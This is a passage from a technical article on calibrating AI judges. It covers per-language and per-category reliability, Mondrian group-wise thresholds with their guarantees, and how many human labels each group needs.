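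Writing the instructions in the language of the translation instead of English raised Gemma's correlation with human judgments from 0.41 to 0.46 but lowered Aya's from 0.33 to 0.22. A group's agreement rate therefore applies only to the judge and prompt used to measure it, and a user who changes either needs to measure it again.

Pairwise comparison is not always safer than direct scoring. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports a test in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The judges' pairwise ranking of models ran opposite to both their own direct scores and native speakers' ratings. The comparisons did not control for length, which may have contributed. The direct scores matched native speakers' ratings of formal grammar, but their correlation with ratings of overall language correctness was only 0.16, too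 small to distinguish from zero.

One likely cause is that models often miss errors in languages they write fluently. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether more than 50 models could tell if sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. The best model scored 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most mistakes were accepting a faulty sentence. Linguists had chosen the sentences to be hard for current models, so the score exaggerates how often judges would fail on ordinary text.

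For a second task, Burkert and colleagues used judges that don't need to read the language being tested. A model translates an English text into a language such as Kinyarwanda and back again, and the judges compare the two English versions. This works for testing translation, but evaluating a chatbot's answers in Kinyarwanda still requires a judge that understands them.

Many researchers never check a judge in the languages where they use it. The multilingual review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examined 33 papers and found that 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, though sometimes not the one that mattered. One paper, for example, built a judge for five languages but compared it with people only in English. Eight made no such comparison, including three that evaluated text in low-resource languages.

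### Differences between tasks

Benchmarks for judges show wide gaps between task categories, even for models with similar average scores. *RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts in six categories. In most categories, the judge must find the one good answer among four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The percentages below are for three language models acting as judges.

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
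|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 75.5 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Precise instructions | 61.9 | 41.9 | 54.4 |
| Mathematics | 89.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Safety | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Staying on topic | 80.5 | 86.2 | 92.1 |
| Average, including ties | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.4 |

The sixth category, ties, covers questions with several correct answers and has its own scoring rule. The three judges' averages are within about four points of each other, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4 on precise instructions and 7 points lower on factual accuracy. A threshold strict enough for one judge's weakest category may be needlessly strict, or too loose, for another judge.

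Precise instructions, such as "answer without the letter u", were the weakest category for all three. This category contains only 160 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. Most of the labels in *RewardBench 2* are not human preferences. Malik and colleagues used programs to check the precise instructions, and for factual accuracy they kept answers on which two language models gave the same assessment. The scores therefore show where judges make mistakes, but not how often a judge would agree with people.

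The scoring method explains part of the gap. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark without the ties category and with the model's reasoning switched off. It was right on 71.7% of prompts overall and 34.0% of those with precise instructions. The judge graded each answer from 1 to 10, and a tie for the highest grade, which occurred on a fifth of all prompts, counted as an error. When Lail and Markham averaged eight grades per answer, ties became rare and accuracy rose to 81.5% overall and 48.8% on precise instructions. Adding one sentence about what to look for raised accuracy in mathematics by 12 points, even with a single grade per answer. Both researchers work for Composo AI, an evaluation company.

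Retraining can also make a judge much less accurate in one category while improving it in the rest. *VERA* (2026) describes a method for periodically adapting a judge to new data. On *RewardBench 2*, a judge with 8 billion parameters improved in the five other categories, but its accuracy on safety fell from 81.4% to 50.4%. For a judge with 14 billion parameters, safety accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.3%. The training data came from general judging examples and chatbot comparisons, and no part of the training specifically targeted safety. An update that looks like an improvement on average can therefore invalidate a threshold for a particular group.

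None of these categories can replace a professional field such as medicine or law, where the relevant human labels come from specialists. A user who needs a guarantee for legal answers should therefore have lawyers label the calibration cases, since good results in "factual accuracy" may not carry over to law. The multilingual review recommends studying medical and legal judging across languages in future work.

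### Difficulty and disagreement between people

The gap in a judge's accuracy between easy and hard cases can be as large as any gap between subjects. The original RewardBench has two chat categories. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes Chat as pairing a good answer with a bad one, and Chat Hard as pairing a great answer with a good one. According to *S2J* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose correctly in 97.5% of Chat pairs and 58.3% of Chat Hard pairs, not far above chance. RISE-Judge, a version trained for judging, scored 92.2% and 76.5%. Training reduced the gap from 39 points to 16 but also lowered accuracy on easy pairs.

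*RM-Bench* (2024) sorts pairs of answers by difficulty. In the hard pairs, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. It tested reward models, which output a score instead of a written verdict. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right on 89.0% of easy pairs, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. Nemotron-340B-Reward did worse on easy pairs (81.0%) and better on hard ones (56.1%), although the two models' averages were less than a point apart.

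A better judge may not raise agreement with humans much on cases that are hard because people themselves disagree. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) used three benchmarks to test 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | What the label records | Pairs | Raw agreement across the 21 judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Preferences of human experts | 2,391 | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
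| JudgeBench | Which answer is objectively correct | 350 | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | Which answer the benchmark's makers chose | 2,981 | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, GPT-4o (2024) scored 83.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) scored 84.9%. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise correct answers, they scored 66.7% and 96.4%. Newer judges are therefore much better at recognising correct answers but hardly better at matching preferences, probably because expert preferences vary, which also limits the agreement target that any judge can reach.

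Watts and colleagues found similar limits. When two people compared the same pair of answers, with ties allowed, they agreed 70% of the time, and the judge matched the human label 69% of the time. An important difference was how often each declared a tie. When people thought both answers contained false statements, the judge still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. A user who calibrates only on pairs with a clear human preference would miss this fault.

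In Norman and colleagues' results, eight of the 21 judges had lower raw agreement but higher kappa on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, had 84.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, compared with 79.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.55 on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues left out human ties when calculating raw agreement on MT-Bench, but apparently kept them for kappa. This explains the low kappas better than the balanced labels they cite as the cause, because balanced labels reduce the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common labels, 84.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.69. Before comparing groups, a user should check that both measures cover the same cases.

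### Agreement among accepted verdicts

All of these studies score every verdict, without abstention. Their results therefore only limit what agreement among accepted verdicts could be. If a is a group's agreement over all verdicts and c is its acceptance rate, agreement among the accepted verdicts lies between

(a + c − 1) / c and a / c,

or between 0% and 100% where the formula goes beyond those limits. With 73% agreement overall and half of the cases accepted, it could be anywhere from 46% to 100%. The result depends on how well confidence ranks the verdicts within the group.

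To reach a target of 1 − α, a judge can accept at most a / (1 − α) of the cases in a group, where a is the share of its verdicts in that group that are right. For a 90% target, Claude Opus 4's results on *RewardBench 2* imply acceptance rates of at most 99% on safety, 83% on mathematics and 47% on precise instructions. Reaching those rates would require confidence scores that rank every right verdict above every wrong one.

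Actual confidence scores are much less informative. Lail and Markham tested whether disagreement among a smaller model's repeated grades could reveal its errors. The AUROC was only 0.60, and they report no separate figures by category. To measure an abstaining judge's performance in each group, researchers would need to record each verdict's confidence, label and group, then repeat the comparison for the verdicts above each possible confidence threshold.

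## A separate threshold for each group

If each calibration case includes its group, the judge's confidence and the human label, a user can set a separate threshold for each group. This method, called Mondrian calibration, gives a guarantee for each group instead of a single guarantee about the average.

### The procedure

For an abstaining judge, Mondrian calibration works as follows.

1. Choose a rule that assigns every case to exactly one group, such as the language of the question. Fix the rule before looking at the calibration labels.
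2. Split the calibration set by group.
3. Within each group g, run the full threshold procedure of Jung and colleagues on that group's cases alone. Call the result λ_g.
4. If a group fails the test at its first threshold, leave it uncertified.
5. For each new case, look up its group and give a verdict only if the judge's confidence is at least λ_g. Abstain on every case from an uncertified group, or from a group with no calibration cases.

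The rule must work on cases that no person has labelled, so it can use the question and the two answers but not the human label. "Pairs on which annotators disagree" is therefore not a usable group. Conformal prediction is less restrictive. Its methods attach to each prediction a set or interval of values that should contain the true value at a chosen rate. In the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the groups may depend on the unknown label, because the method tests each possible label in turn against the calibration cases that would share its group.

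Mondrian calibration comes from this field. Vovk, Lindsay, Nouretdinov and Gammerman proposed it in *Mondrian Confidence Machine*, which Vovk lists on the web page *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which documents a software library, describes an early example in which a predictor for handwritten digits kept its overall error rate near the intended 5% but was wrong on 11.7% of the fives.

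Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tested separate calibration for each group on 4,601 emails. With one calibration for all messages and a 5% error target, the predictor was wrong on 3.6% of legitimate messages and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight random splits. With separate calibrations for legitimate messages and spam, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%. The share of messages for which the predictor could not rule out either label rose slightly, from 0.4% to 1.2%.

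Groups can also have different targets. Vovk's example is a spam filter, where losing a legitimate message does more harm than letting spam through. A user could require 95% agreement on medical answers and 85% on small talk. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) notes that each group can also have its own scoring measure, so a developer could use Simulated Annotators in one language and the judge's own probability in another.

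### The guarantee and its proof

For each group g, the procedure guarantees that

P(verdict = human label | confidence ≥ λ_g, group = g) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof reduces each group to the case that Jung and colleagues already solved.

1. Record which group each calibration case belongs to, and let n_g be the number in group g. Since the cases are independent draws and the grouping rule is fixed, these n_g cases are independent draws from the distribution of group g.
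2. The threshold λ_g depends on these cases and no others. Step 3 of the procedure is therefore the original procedure with group g as the whole population, and it yields a threshold that misses the target with probability at most δ.
3. This holds for every value of n_g. If n_g is too small for any threshold to pass, the judge gives no verdicts in the group, so it cannot miss the target there. The bound therefore also holds when n_g is itself random.

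The first step requires the user to fix the groups in advance. Suppose a user sees Bengali fail and then merges it with Hindi, where the judge did well. The grouping now depends on the labels, so the cases in the merged group are no longer a fresh sample from that group.

The failure probability δ applies to each group separately, so with several groups, the chance that at least one misses its target can exceed δ unless the user corrects for the number of groups.

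Vovk proves a similar result that has no δ and holds for each group on average over calibration sets. In the email test, separate calibration brought the average error on spam to 5.2%, but the error ranged from 2.9% to 7.9% across the eight runs.

### Three languages with three thresholds

In the earlier example, one threshold gave 96% agreement in English, 88% in Spanish and 60% in Bengali. Suppose that threshold was 0.85. The user now labels 300 pairs in each language and calibrates a separate threshold for each, with α and δ both at 0.10. The counts are again invented.

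| Language | Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Upper bound | First threshold that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 240 | 16 | 9.2% | 0.65 (21 of 258, bound 10.8%) |
| Spanish | 0.90 | 84 | 4 | 9.3% | 0.85 (13 of 112, bound 16.5%) |
| Bengali | none | 0 | – | – | 0.95 (9 of 30, bound 43%) |

The Spanish threshold rises and the English one falls. Bengali fails at the highest threshold on the list, so every Bengali case goes to a person. In this example, the judge's confidence ranks its Bengali verdicts poorly, and 30% of them are wrong even at 0.95. If the judge had been overconfident but had ranked its verdicts well, a high threshold might have passed. For instance, one disagreement among 40 accepted cases gives a bound of 9.4%.

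If these rates carry over to the original 2,000 cases, the judge gives verdicts on about 1,120 English cases and 112 Spanish cases, or 1,232 in total, compared with 1,000 under the single threshold. Overall agreement stays at about 93%. The extra verdicts come from English, where the single threshold was stricter than a 90% target requires. They lower agreement in English from 96% to 93%. Keeping it at 96% requires a stricter target for English.

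### Changes in the mix and changes within a group

The proof doesn't depend on how common each group is, so the calibration set doesn't need to match the real mix of cases. In the example, Bengali makes up a tenth of the cases but a third of the labels. With a single threshold, this oversampling would have distorted the estimate of average agreement.

The same property keeps the overall disagreement rate at or below α when the mix of groups changes after deployment, because a weighted average of group rates cannot exceed α if none of the rates does. Under the single threshold, overall agreement fell to 84% when Bengali grew to 30% of the accepted verdicts. With the new thresholds, many more Bengali cases would give people more work but leave agreement among accepted verdicts unchanged.

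The proof requires new cases in a group to resemble the calibration cases from that group. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* states this condition as exchangeability within every class. If Spanish speakers start to ask different questions, the Spanish guarantee can fail, because a group's disagreement rate is a weighted average over the kinds of case in it. Suppose 80% of the accepted Spanish verdicts concern everyday questions, with 2% disagreement, and 20% concern law, with 16%. The rate for Spanish is then 4.8%, which matches the calibration result. If legal questions grow to 70% of the accepted verdicts, the rate rises to 11.8%, even though the judge is no worse at either kind.

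Splitting Spanish into legal and everyday cases would remove this problem between the two groups, but it would remain within each. A user should therefore choose groups whose shares are likely to change, and check each group with fresh labels from time to time.

### Score intervals from a vision judge

The closest experiment to Mondrian calibration of an AI judge uses scores instead of choices between two answers. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied three judges that rate an answer to a question about an image from 1 to 5. A small neural network turned the probabilities a judge gave to the five scores into an interval that should contain the human score 90% of the time. These judges never abstain. When a judge is unsure, the interval gets wider, and an interval from 1 to 5 carries no information.

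The data were 5,717 answers from 14 sets of visual tasks, with each answer rated by one person. Kumar and colleagues first calibrated each set separately. For LLaVA-Critic-7B, an open model trained for judging, the average interval width ranged from 2.08 for judging the aesthetics of images to 3.50 for questions about infographics. The maximum width is 4, so the intervals covered about half of the scale for aesthetics and seven-eighths for infographics. The widths for the other two judges, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed a similar order across tasks, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.82 with LLaVA-Critic's widths.

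They then sorted the 14 sets into three groups by width and compared a single calibration for all cases with a separate calibration for each group. For this comparison, they aligned the ends of the intervals with whole scores.

| Group | Coverage, one calibration | Coverage, one per group | Width, one calibration | Width, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.0% | 97.5% | 3.55 | 2.96 |
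| Medium | 99.1% | 98.7% | 3.60 | 3.49 |
| Hard | 96.7% | 98.2% | 3.63 | 3.78 |

Calibrating each group separately made intervals for the easy group 16.6% narrower and raised coverage in the hard group by 1.5 points. The single calibration had already covered the hard group far more often than the 90% target. Most of this excess came from aligning intervals with whole scores, which raised LLaVA-Critic's overall coverage from 90.0% to 98.1%. The main benefit of splitting was for the easy group, whose intervals no longer had to be nearly as wide as those for infographics.

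The experiment departs from the theorem in two ways. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, they used the same calibration cases to train the neural network and to set the width of its intervals. They also say they chose the groups on a separate pilot sample, but the calibration and test halves together contain all 5,717 cases, so the pilot cases must be among them. Reusing the pilot cases probably has little effect, because there are only three broad groups.

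Where a scoring judge has a wider interval, an abstaining judge has a higher threshold and a lower acceptance rate. Easy groups should still gain verdicts and hard groups lose them, but the percentages do not carry over. Which groups are hard might also differ. Questions about charts had wide intervals (3.08), yet LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated with human scores most strongly on this set, out of all 14. Kumar and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison for such tasks, so a group that is hard for a judge to score may be easier when the judge picks the better answer.

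### Survey answers in twelve small cells

Splitting can also seem to make groups less equal. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested models that predict people's answers to a survey question, with no AI judge involved. On a five-point scale, 4,591 American adults rated how positive or negative they expect AI's impact to be. For each person, the method returns a set of answers that should contain the real one 90% of the time. They divided people into 12 cells by race and education and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits.

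Rafe and Das measure inequality as the gap in coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered cells in each split, averaged over the splits. With their strongest model, XGBoost, Mondrian calibration raised this gap from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points. The average set also grew slightly, from 3.24 to 3.28 answers. They conclude that calibrating each group separately is not a reliable way to make coverage fairer.

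Their results for individual cells support a milder conclusion. Averaged over the splits, coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% under the single threshold and from 89.7% to 93.5% under separate ones, so the spread narrowed from 5.6 points to 3.8. Coverage for Black college graduates, the lowest of any cell under the single threshold, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%. The number of cells below 90% fell from four to two, and those two were short by 0.3 points or less.

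The two measures differ because of chance variation in small cells. The smallest cell averaged 32 people for calibration and about as many for testing. If its true coverage is 90%, the coverage observed among 32 test respondents will typically be off by about 5 points. A threshold set on 32 people adds a similar error, since its true coverage varies by about 5 points between calibration sets. The common threshold is set on 1,383 people, and its overall coverage varies by less than a point. Separate thresholds therefore remove lasting differences between cells but add random ones, and the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 cells is very sensitive to randomness.

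Rafe and Das also point out that the theorem treats all respondents equally, whereas their evaluation uses survey weights to represent the US population. But the weights cannot explain the wider gap, because without them the gap grows even more, from about 11.5 to 13.7 points.

The theorem's assumption held at least approximately here, because random splits make calibration and test respondents comparable within each cell. But the theorem guarantees at least 90% coverage in each cell only on average over calibration sets. It doesn't limit the gap within a single split, which matters to a user who calibrates only once. The procedure with a δ accounts for this variation by making the judge abstain more in small groups.

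Rafe and Das tried a compromise that pulls each cell's threshold towards the common one:

threshold = w × (cell's threshold) + (1 − w) × (common threshold), where w = n_g / (n_g + 50).

The weight w ranged from 0.39 in the smallest cell to 0.88 in the largest. For Black college graduates, the average set grew by at most 0.16 answers instead of 0.44, and the overall gap returned to 13.3 points. But the compromise has no guarantee for individual cells, and average coverage for Black college graduates was 89.5%, just under the target. Sharing labels between small groups while keeping a guarantee requires a different method.

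### Small high-risk groups in Alzheimer's forecasts

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger shortfalls in models that forecast brain scans, test scores and other markers of Alzheimer's disease. Each forecast comes with a band that should contain all of a patient's future values at a visit. The table gives coverage at a 95% target in a cohort of 400 people. The researchers divided the patients into ten parts, called folds, and the last column shows a repair that pools data across them.

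| Subgroup | Test visits | One band for all | Separate bands | Separate bands, pooled folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Severe symptoms (CDR-SB above 4) | 40 | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Low cognitive score (MMSE below 24) | 45 | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |

Separate calibration made coverage worse in every row, and most of all in the small high-risk groups, because Zhong and colleagues changed the standard method. With n calibration cases, conformal prediction sets the width of the band to the error with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. For a 95% target and fewer than 19 cases, this rank is higher than n, so no such error exists and the standard method makes the band infinitely wide. Zhong and colleagues considered an infinite band useless to a doctor and used the largest observed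 error instead.

The effect of that choice is easy to calculate. A new case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and it falls outside the band only if its error is the largest of all. Coverage is therefore

n / (n + 1),

which is 90% with nine calibration cases and 80% with four. The formula fits the data well. Across 1,346 cells in this cohort, at the 95% target, observed coverage differed from the predicted value by an average of only 0.2 points.

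The cells were so small because the study used its folds to train a model on about 290 patients in each round, calibrate it on 73 and test it on 37. Dividing the 73 by subgroup and length of follow-up left about 17 visits in a typical cell, far below the hundred or so that Vovk advises. The theorem applies only with the infinite band, so the study's result does not contradict it. An abstaining judge would make the equivalent mistake if it kept giving verdicts at the highest threshold in a group that had failed the first test.

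Where cells were larger, separate calibration brought coverage up to the target. With a 90% target, a single band for everyone covered 88.9% of visits by people with at least one copy of APOE4, because the forecasts had more large errors in this group than in the rest. A separate band for this group raised its coverage to 91.6%.

The repair adds calibration scores from the other nine folds, which raises the number of visits in a typical cell from 17 to 78. It restored coverage in most groups but has a weaker guarantee. The scores come from different models, some of which were trained on the patients now used for testing, so the calibration and test scores are no longer exactly exchangeable. The proven minimum coverage is roughly 1 − 2α, or about 90% for a 95% target, and it applies to the average over all patients, not to each subgroup.

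The high-risk figures are also uncertain. The 45 visits by people with two APOE4 copies include repeat visits by the same patients, and the 95% interval for the 57.8% figure runs from 51% to 78%. Calibrating each length of follow-up separately avoided most of the dependence between visits.

Judges' calibration sets often contain the same kind of dependence, because researchers collect many answers to each question. Watts and colleagues collected more than 2,000 comparisons per Indian language, but from only 20 questions in each. If the judge misunderstands one question, it may be wrong on a hundred comparisons, so the binomial bound would make the threshold look much safer than it is. Keeping one randomly chosen comparison per question would restore independence if the questions are independent draws. But that would leave only 20 cases per language, and certifying 90% agreement at δ = 0.10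 requires at least 22, even with no disagreements.

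## How many human labels each group needs

The number of labels a group needs depends mainly on how far the judge's disagreement with people falls below the limit α. Adding groups raises the number each one needs only slowly, but the user has to collect separate labels for every group.

### The minimum for each group

The fewest labels are enough when the judge matches the human label on every accepted case. The upper bound on its disagreement rate, 1 − δ^(1/n) for n such cases, is at most α when

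n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.1 the ratio is 21.9, which gives the minimum of 22 in the earlier examples.

If a user calibrates 20 groups separately and each has a 10% chance of missing its target, the chance that at least one misses is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below δ by testing each of G groups at δ/G. The chance that at least one group misses is never more than the sum of the groups' separate chances, which is at most G × δ/G = δ.

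The table gives the minimum number of accepted cases per group, with no disagreements and a total failure probability of 0.1.

| Limit α | 1 group | 5 groups | 20 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 77 | 104 | 135 |
| 10% | 22 | 38 | 51 | 66 |
| 20% | 11 | 18 | 24 | 31 |

With a hundred groups, each needs only three times as many cases as a single group would, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Salem and colleagues, whose models answer multiple-choice questions, drop groups with fewer than 30 calibration cases because groups that small could not be certified even with zero errors. That cut-off is too low for five groups at α = δ = 0.1, where each group needs 38 cases that the model answers.

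### Allowing for disagreements

Let r be the disagreement rate among a group's accepted calibration cases. The test asks how often a judge whose true rate is α would show a rate of r or lower by luck. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits that chance to

exp(−n × KL(r, α)), where KL(r, α) = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can tell the two rates apart. It is zero when r = α and grows as r falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this exponential as one of their test statistics. It drops to δ or below once

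n ≥ ln(1/δ) / KL(r, α).

With no disagreements, KL(0, α) equals −ln(1 − α), and the formula gives the same minimum as before. For r = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the divergence is 0.0167, so about 138 accepted cases are enough. With 20 groups, ln(1/δ) rises from 2.30 to 5.30, which raises the requirement to about 317 accepted cases.

The exact Clopper–Pearson bound needs fewer human labels. A threshold passes with 4 disagreements in 78 cases at δ = 0.1, and with 11 in 222 at δ = 0.005. The table compares the two methods; figures for the exact bound are rounded to two significant digits.

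| Limit α | Observed rate r | 1 group, formula | 1 group, exact | 20 groups, formula | 20 groups, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 288 | 160 | 663 | 480 |
| 10% | 2% | 45 | 38 | 103 | 90 |
| 10% | 5% | 138 | 78 | 317 | 220 |
| 10% | 7% | 417 | 200 | 959 | 640 |
| 10% | 8% | 972 | 410 | 2,236 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 10% | 63 | 38 | 144 | 110 |

The number of labels needed rises steeply as r approaches α, because the divergence is then roughly (α − r)² / (2α(1 − α)). Halving the gap between r and α therefore takes about four times as many labels. At r = 9% and α = 10%, the formula gives about 4,000 accepted cases for a single group. A stricter threshold with a lower r may need fewer labels to certify.

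The formula's larger numbers are better for planning, because a judge with a true disagreement rate of 5% will often show slightly more than 5% in a small sample. Such a judge passes the exact test only 65% of the time with 78 accepted cases, 75% with 138, and 86% with 152.

### From accepted cases to labels collected

If the user draws cases at random within a group, only some of them reach the threshold. The number of labels to collect is therefore n divided by the group's acceptance rate c. When all G groups have the same r and c, the total is

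G × ln(G/δ) / (c × KL(r, α)).

The table applies this formula with α = δ = 0.1 and an acceptance rate of 50%.

| Groups | Labels per group, r = 5% | Total, r = 5% | Total, r = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled) | 276 | 276 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 468 | 2,300 | 16,500 |
| 20 | 634 | 12,700 | 89,500 |
| 100 | 827 | 82,700 | 583,000 |

Certifying 20 groups separately takes 46 times as many labels as one pooled certificate. Repeating the work in each group accounts for a factor of 20, and the Bonferroni correction accounts for the remaining factor of 2.3. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), which studies how to allocate repeated judge calls, puts human evaluation at $5 per judgment. At that price, the labels would cost about $1,400 for the pooled certificate and about $63,000 for the 20 separate ones. Using the majority label from three annotators would triple both costs.

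In practice, groups need different numbers of labels, and the hard ones account for most of the total. Among 20 groups, one with 2% disagreement and 80% acceptance needs about 130 labels, while one with 8% disagreement and 30% acceptance needs about 7,500.

The calibration sets in published experiments are too small to split this way. Jung et al. and Jin et al. each used 500 labelled pairs, which would give 20 groups 25 pairs each. At 60% acceptance, about 15 pairs per group would count, fewer than the minimum of 22 needed even without a correction.

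The labels counted for each group must also come from independent cases. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a judge that passed an overall reliability test on 485 tasks. On the subset with precise instructions, the judge strictly matched the reference preference in only 58 of 154 calls. Each task was judged twice, once for each order of the answers, so the 154 calls represent only 77 independent tasks. The study presents such subset figures as descriptive and provides no certificates for them.

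### Holm's correction and other ways to save labels

Holm's correction, published in 1979, is never stricter than Bonferroni's and often passes more groups. It uses each group's p-value, which is the chance that a judge with a true disagreement rate of α would produce as few disagreements as the user observed. The procedure below assumes one threshold per group, fixed in advance.

1. Sort the groups from the smallest p-value to the largest.
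2. Compare the smallest with δ/G, the next with δ/(G − 1), and so on, until the last group faces the full δ.
3. Stop at the first group that fails, and certify only those before it.

The total failure probability stays at or below δ. Suppose m groups really exceed the limit. Before the procedure wrongly passes the first of them, it can have passed at most the G − m good groups, so the level it applies is at most δ/m. The chance that any of the m bad groups has a p-value that low is at most m × δ/m = δ.

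In the earlier three-language example, the p-values were about 0.05 for English and 0.07 for Spanish. Both thresholds passed at δ = 0.1, but neither would pass at 0.033, the Bonferroni level for three groups. Suppose more labels lowered the p-values to 0.02 and 0.04, while Bengali still failed badly. Bonferroni would then certify only English. Holm would certify English at 0.033 and then Spanish at 0.05. Bengali would be tested last, so its failure would not affect the other two.

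Holm's method saves little at the planning stage, because the user doesn't know in advance which group will come last. It also needs an adjustment when the user searches for thresholds, such as the sequential graphical testing described by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Each group starts with δ/G, which carries over to the next threshold on its list each time one passes. If all of a group's thresholds pass, its share goes to the other groups.

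The correction for groups doesn't cover the search over thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing needs no further correction for that search, but only if it stops at the first failure. Salem and colleagues keep the loosest of 100 thresholds that passes, even if a stricter one failed, and divide δ only by the number of groups, so their failure probability can exceed δ. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for the search in one of its comparison methods by testing 20 candidate thresholds at δ/20 each. Doing this in each of 20 groups would mean testing at δ/400, which would raise the minimum for α = 0.1 from 51 accepted cases to 79.

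A user who applies one common threshold to all groups doesn't need to correct for the number of groups. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the user can compare the largest p-value across the groups with the full δ. A threshold that is bad for some group can pass only if that group passes its own test by luck, which happens with probability at most δ. At 5% disagreement, each group then needs about 138 accepted cases instead of 317. But the worst group determines the threshold for all of them, so a group like Bengali in the example would leave the judge with no verdicts in any language.

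Separate guarantees need no correction when each one supports its own decision. If a different team runs the judge in each language, a bad Korean threshold doesn't affect the Spanish team. But with 20 groups and δ = 0.1, the expected number of thresholds that miss their targets is at most two, not zero, so a company that advertises 90% agreement in every language needs the simultaneous guarantee.

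### Choosing which cases to label

Randomly sampling all traffic is an inefficient way to collect labels for small groups. If a group supplies 1% of cases, collecting the 634 labels from the table for that group would mean labelling about 63,400 cases overall. The user can avoid this with stratified sampling, which means sorting unlabelled cases into groups first and drawing a fixed number from each.

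The cases for human labeling must still be drawn at random within each group, because picking the ones that look hardest would distort the disagreement rate. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which covers monitoring deployed models as their data change, likewise samples uniformly within each slice of the data when each slice needs its own guarantee.

The judge's confidence is also known before anyone labels a case. Cases below the lowest threshold on the list affect none of the tests, so the user can sample only from the rest. If the lowest threshold accepts half of the cases and passes, a group needs 317 labels instead of 634. The user risks setting the lowest threshold too high and missing a looser one that would have passed.

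Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, extend this idea with BARGAIN, a method for cascades that pair a cheap language model with an expensive one. The expensive model, rather than people, provides the labels. BARGAIN starts at a high threshold, draws random records above it, and tests the threshold again after each label. If the threshold passes the test, BARGAIN moves to a lower one. It stops when further labels seem unlikely to help.

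Checking after every label would raise the failure probability of an ordinary binomial test, so BARGAIN uses a test based on betting. A simple version for a judge starts with a score of 1. With α = 0.1 and an expected disagreement rate of 5%, each agreement multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or 1.056, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or one half. The threshold passes when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 10 here. If the true disagreement rate is α or more, the expected score never rises above 1, and the score has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however often the user checks it. If the true rate is 5%, the logarithm of the score grows by KL(0.05, 0.1) per case on average, so passing takes roughly 138 cases, as in the formula. A better judge passes sooner, and the user can spend the remaining labels on another group.

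BARGAIN certifies thresholds, and one version sets a separate threshold for each class the cheap model predicts. A user could similarly run it once per language, dividing δ among the languages. On eight datasets, BARGAIN reduced the use of the expensive model by up to 86% more than SUPG, an earlier method. SUPG relies on a large-sample approximation, and in some tests it missed its target more than 75% of the time, even though the failure probability was set at 10%. BARGAIN's guarantee covers the dataset it samples from, so future cases must resemble that dataset for the threshold to apply to them.

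Other methods are more likely to label some cases than others, and reweight the results to correct for this. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) divides each observed error by the probability of labelling that case, which keeps the estimate unbiased, and uses the result in a betting test. The method certifies a setting at every step, and its main example is image classification. But the proof assumes that errors never increase as the system becomes more cautious, and it averages over all cases. The disagreement rate among accepted verdicts can rise as a judge becomes more cautious, and it averages over accepted cases only.

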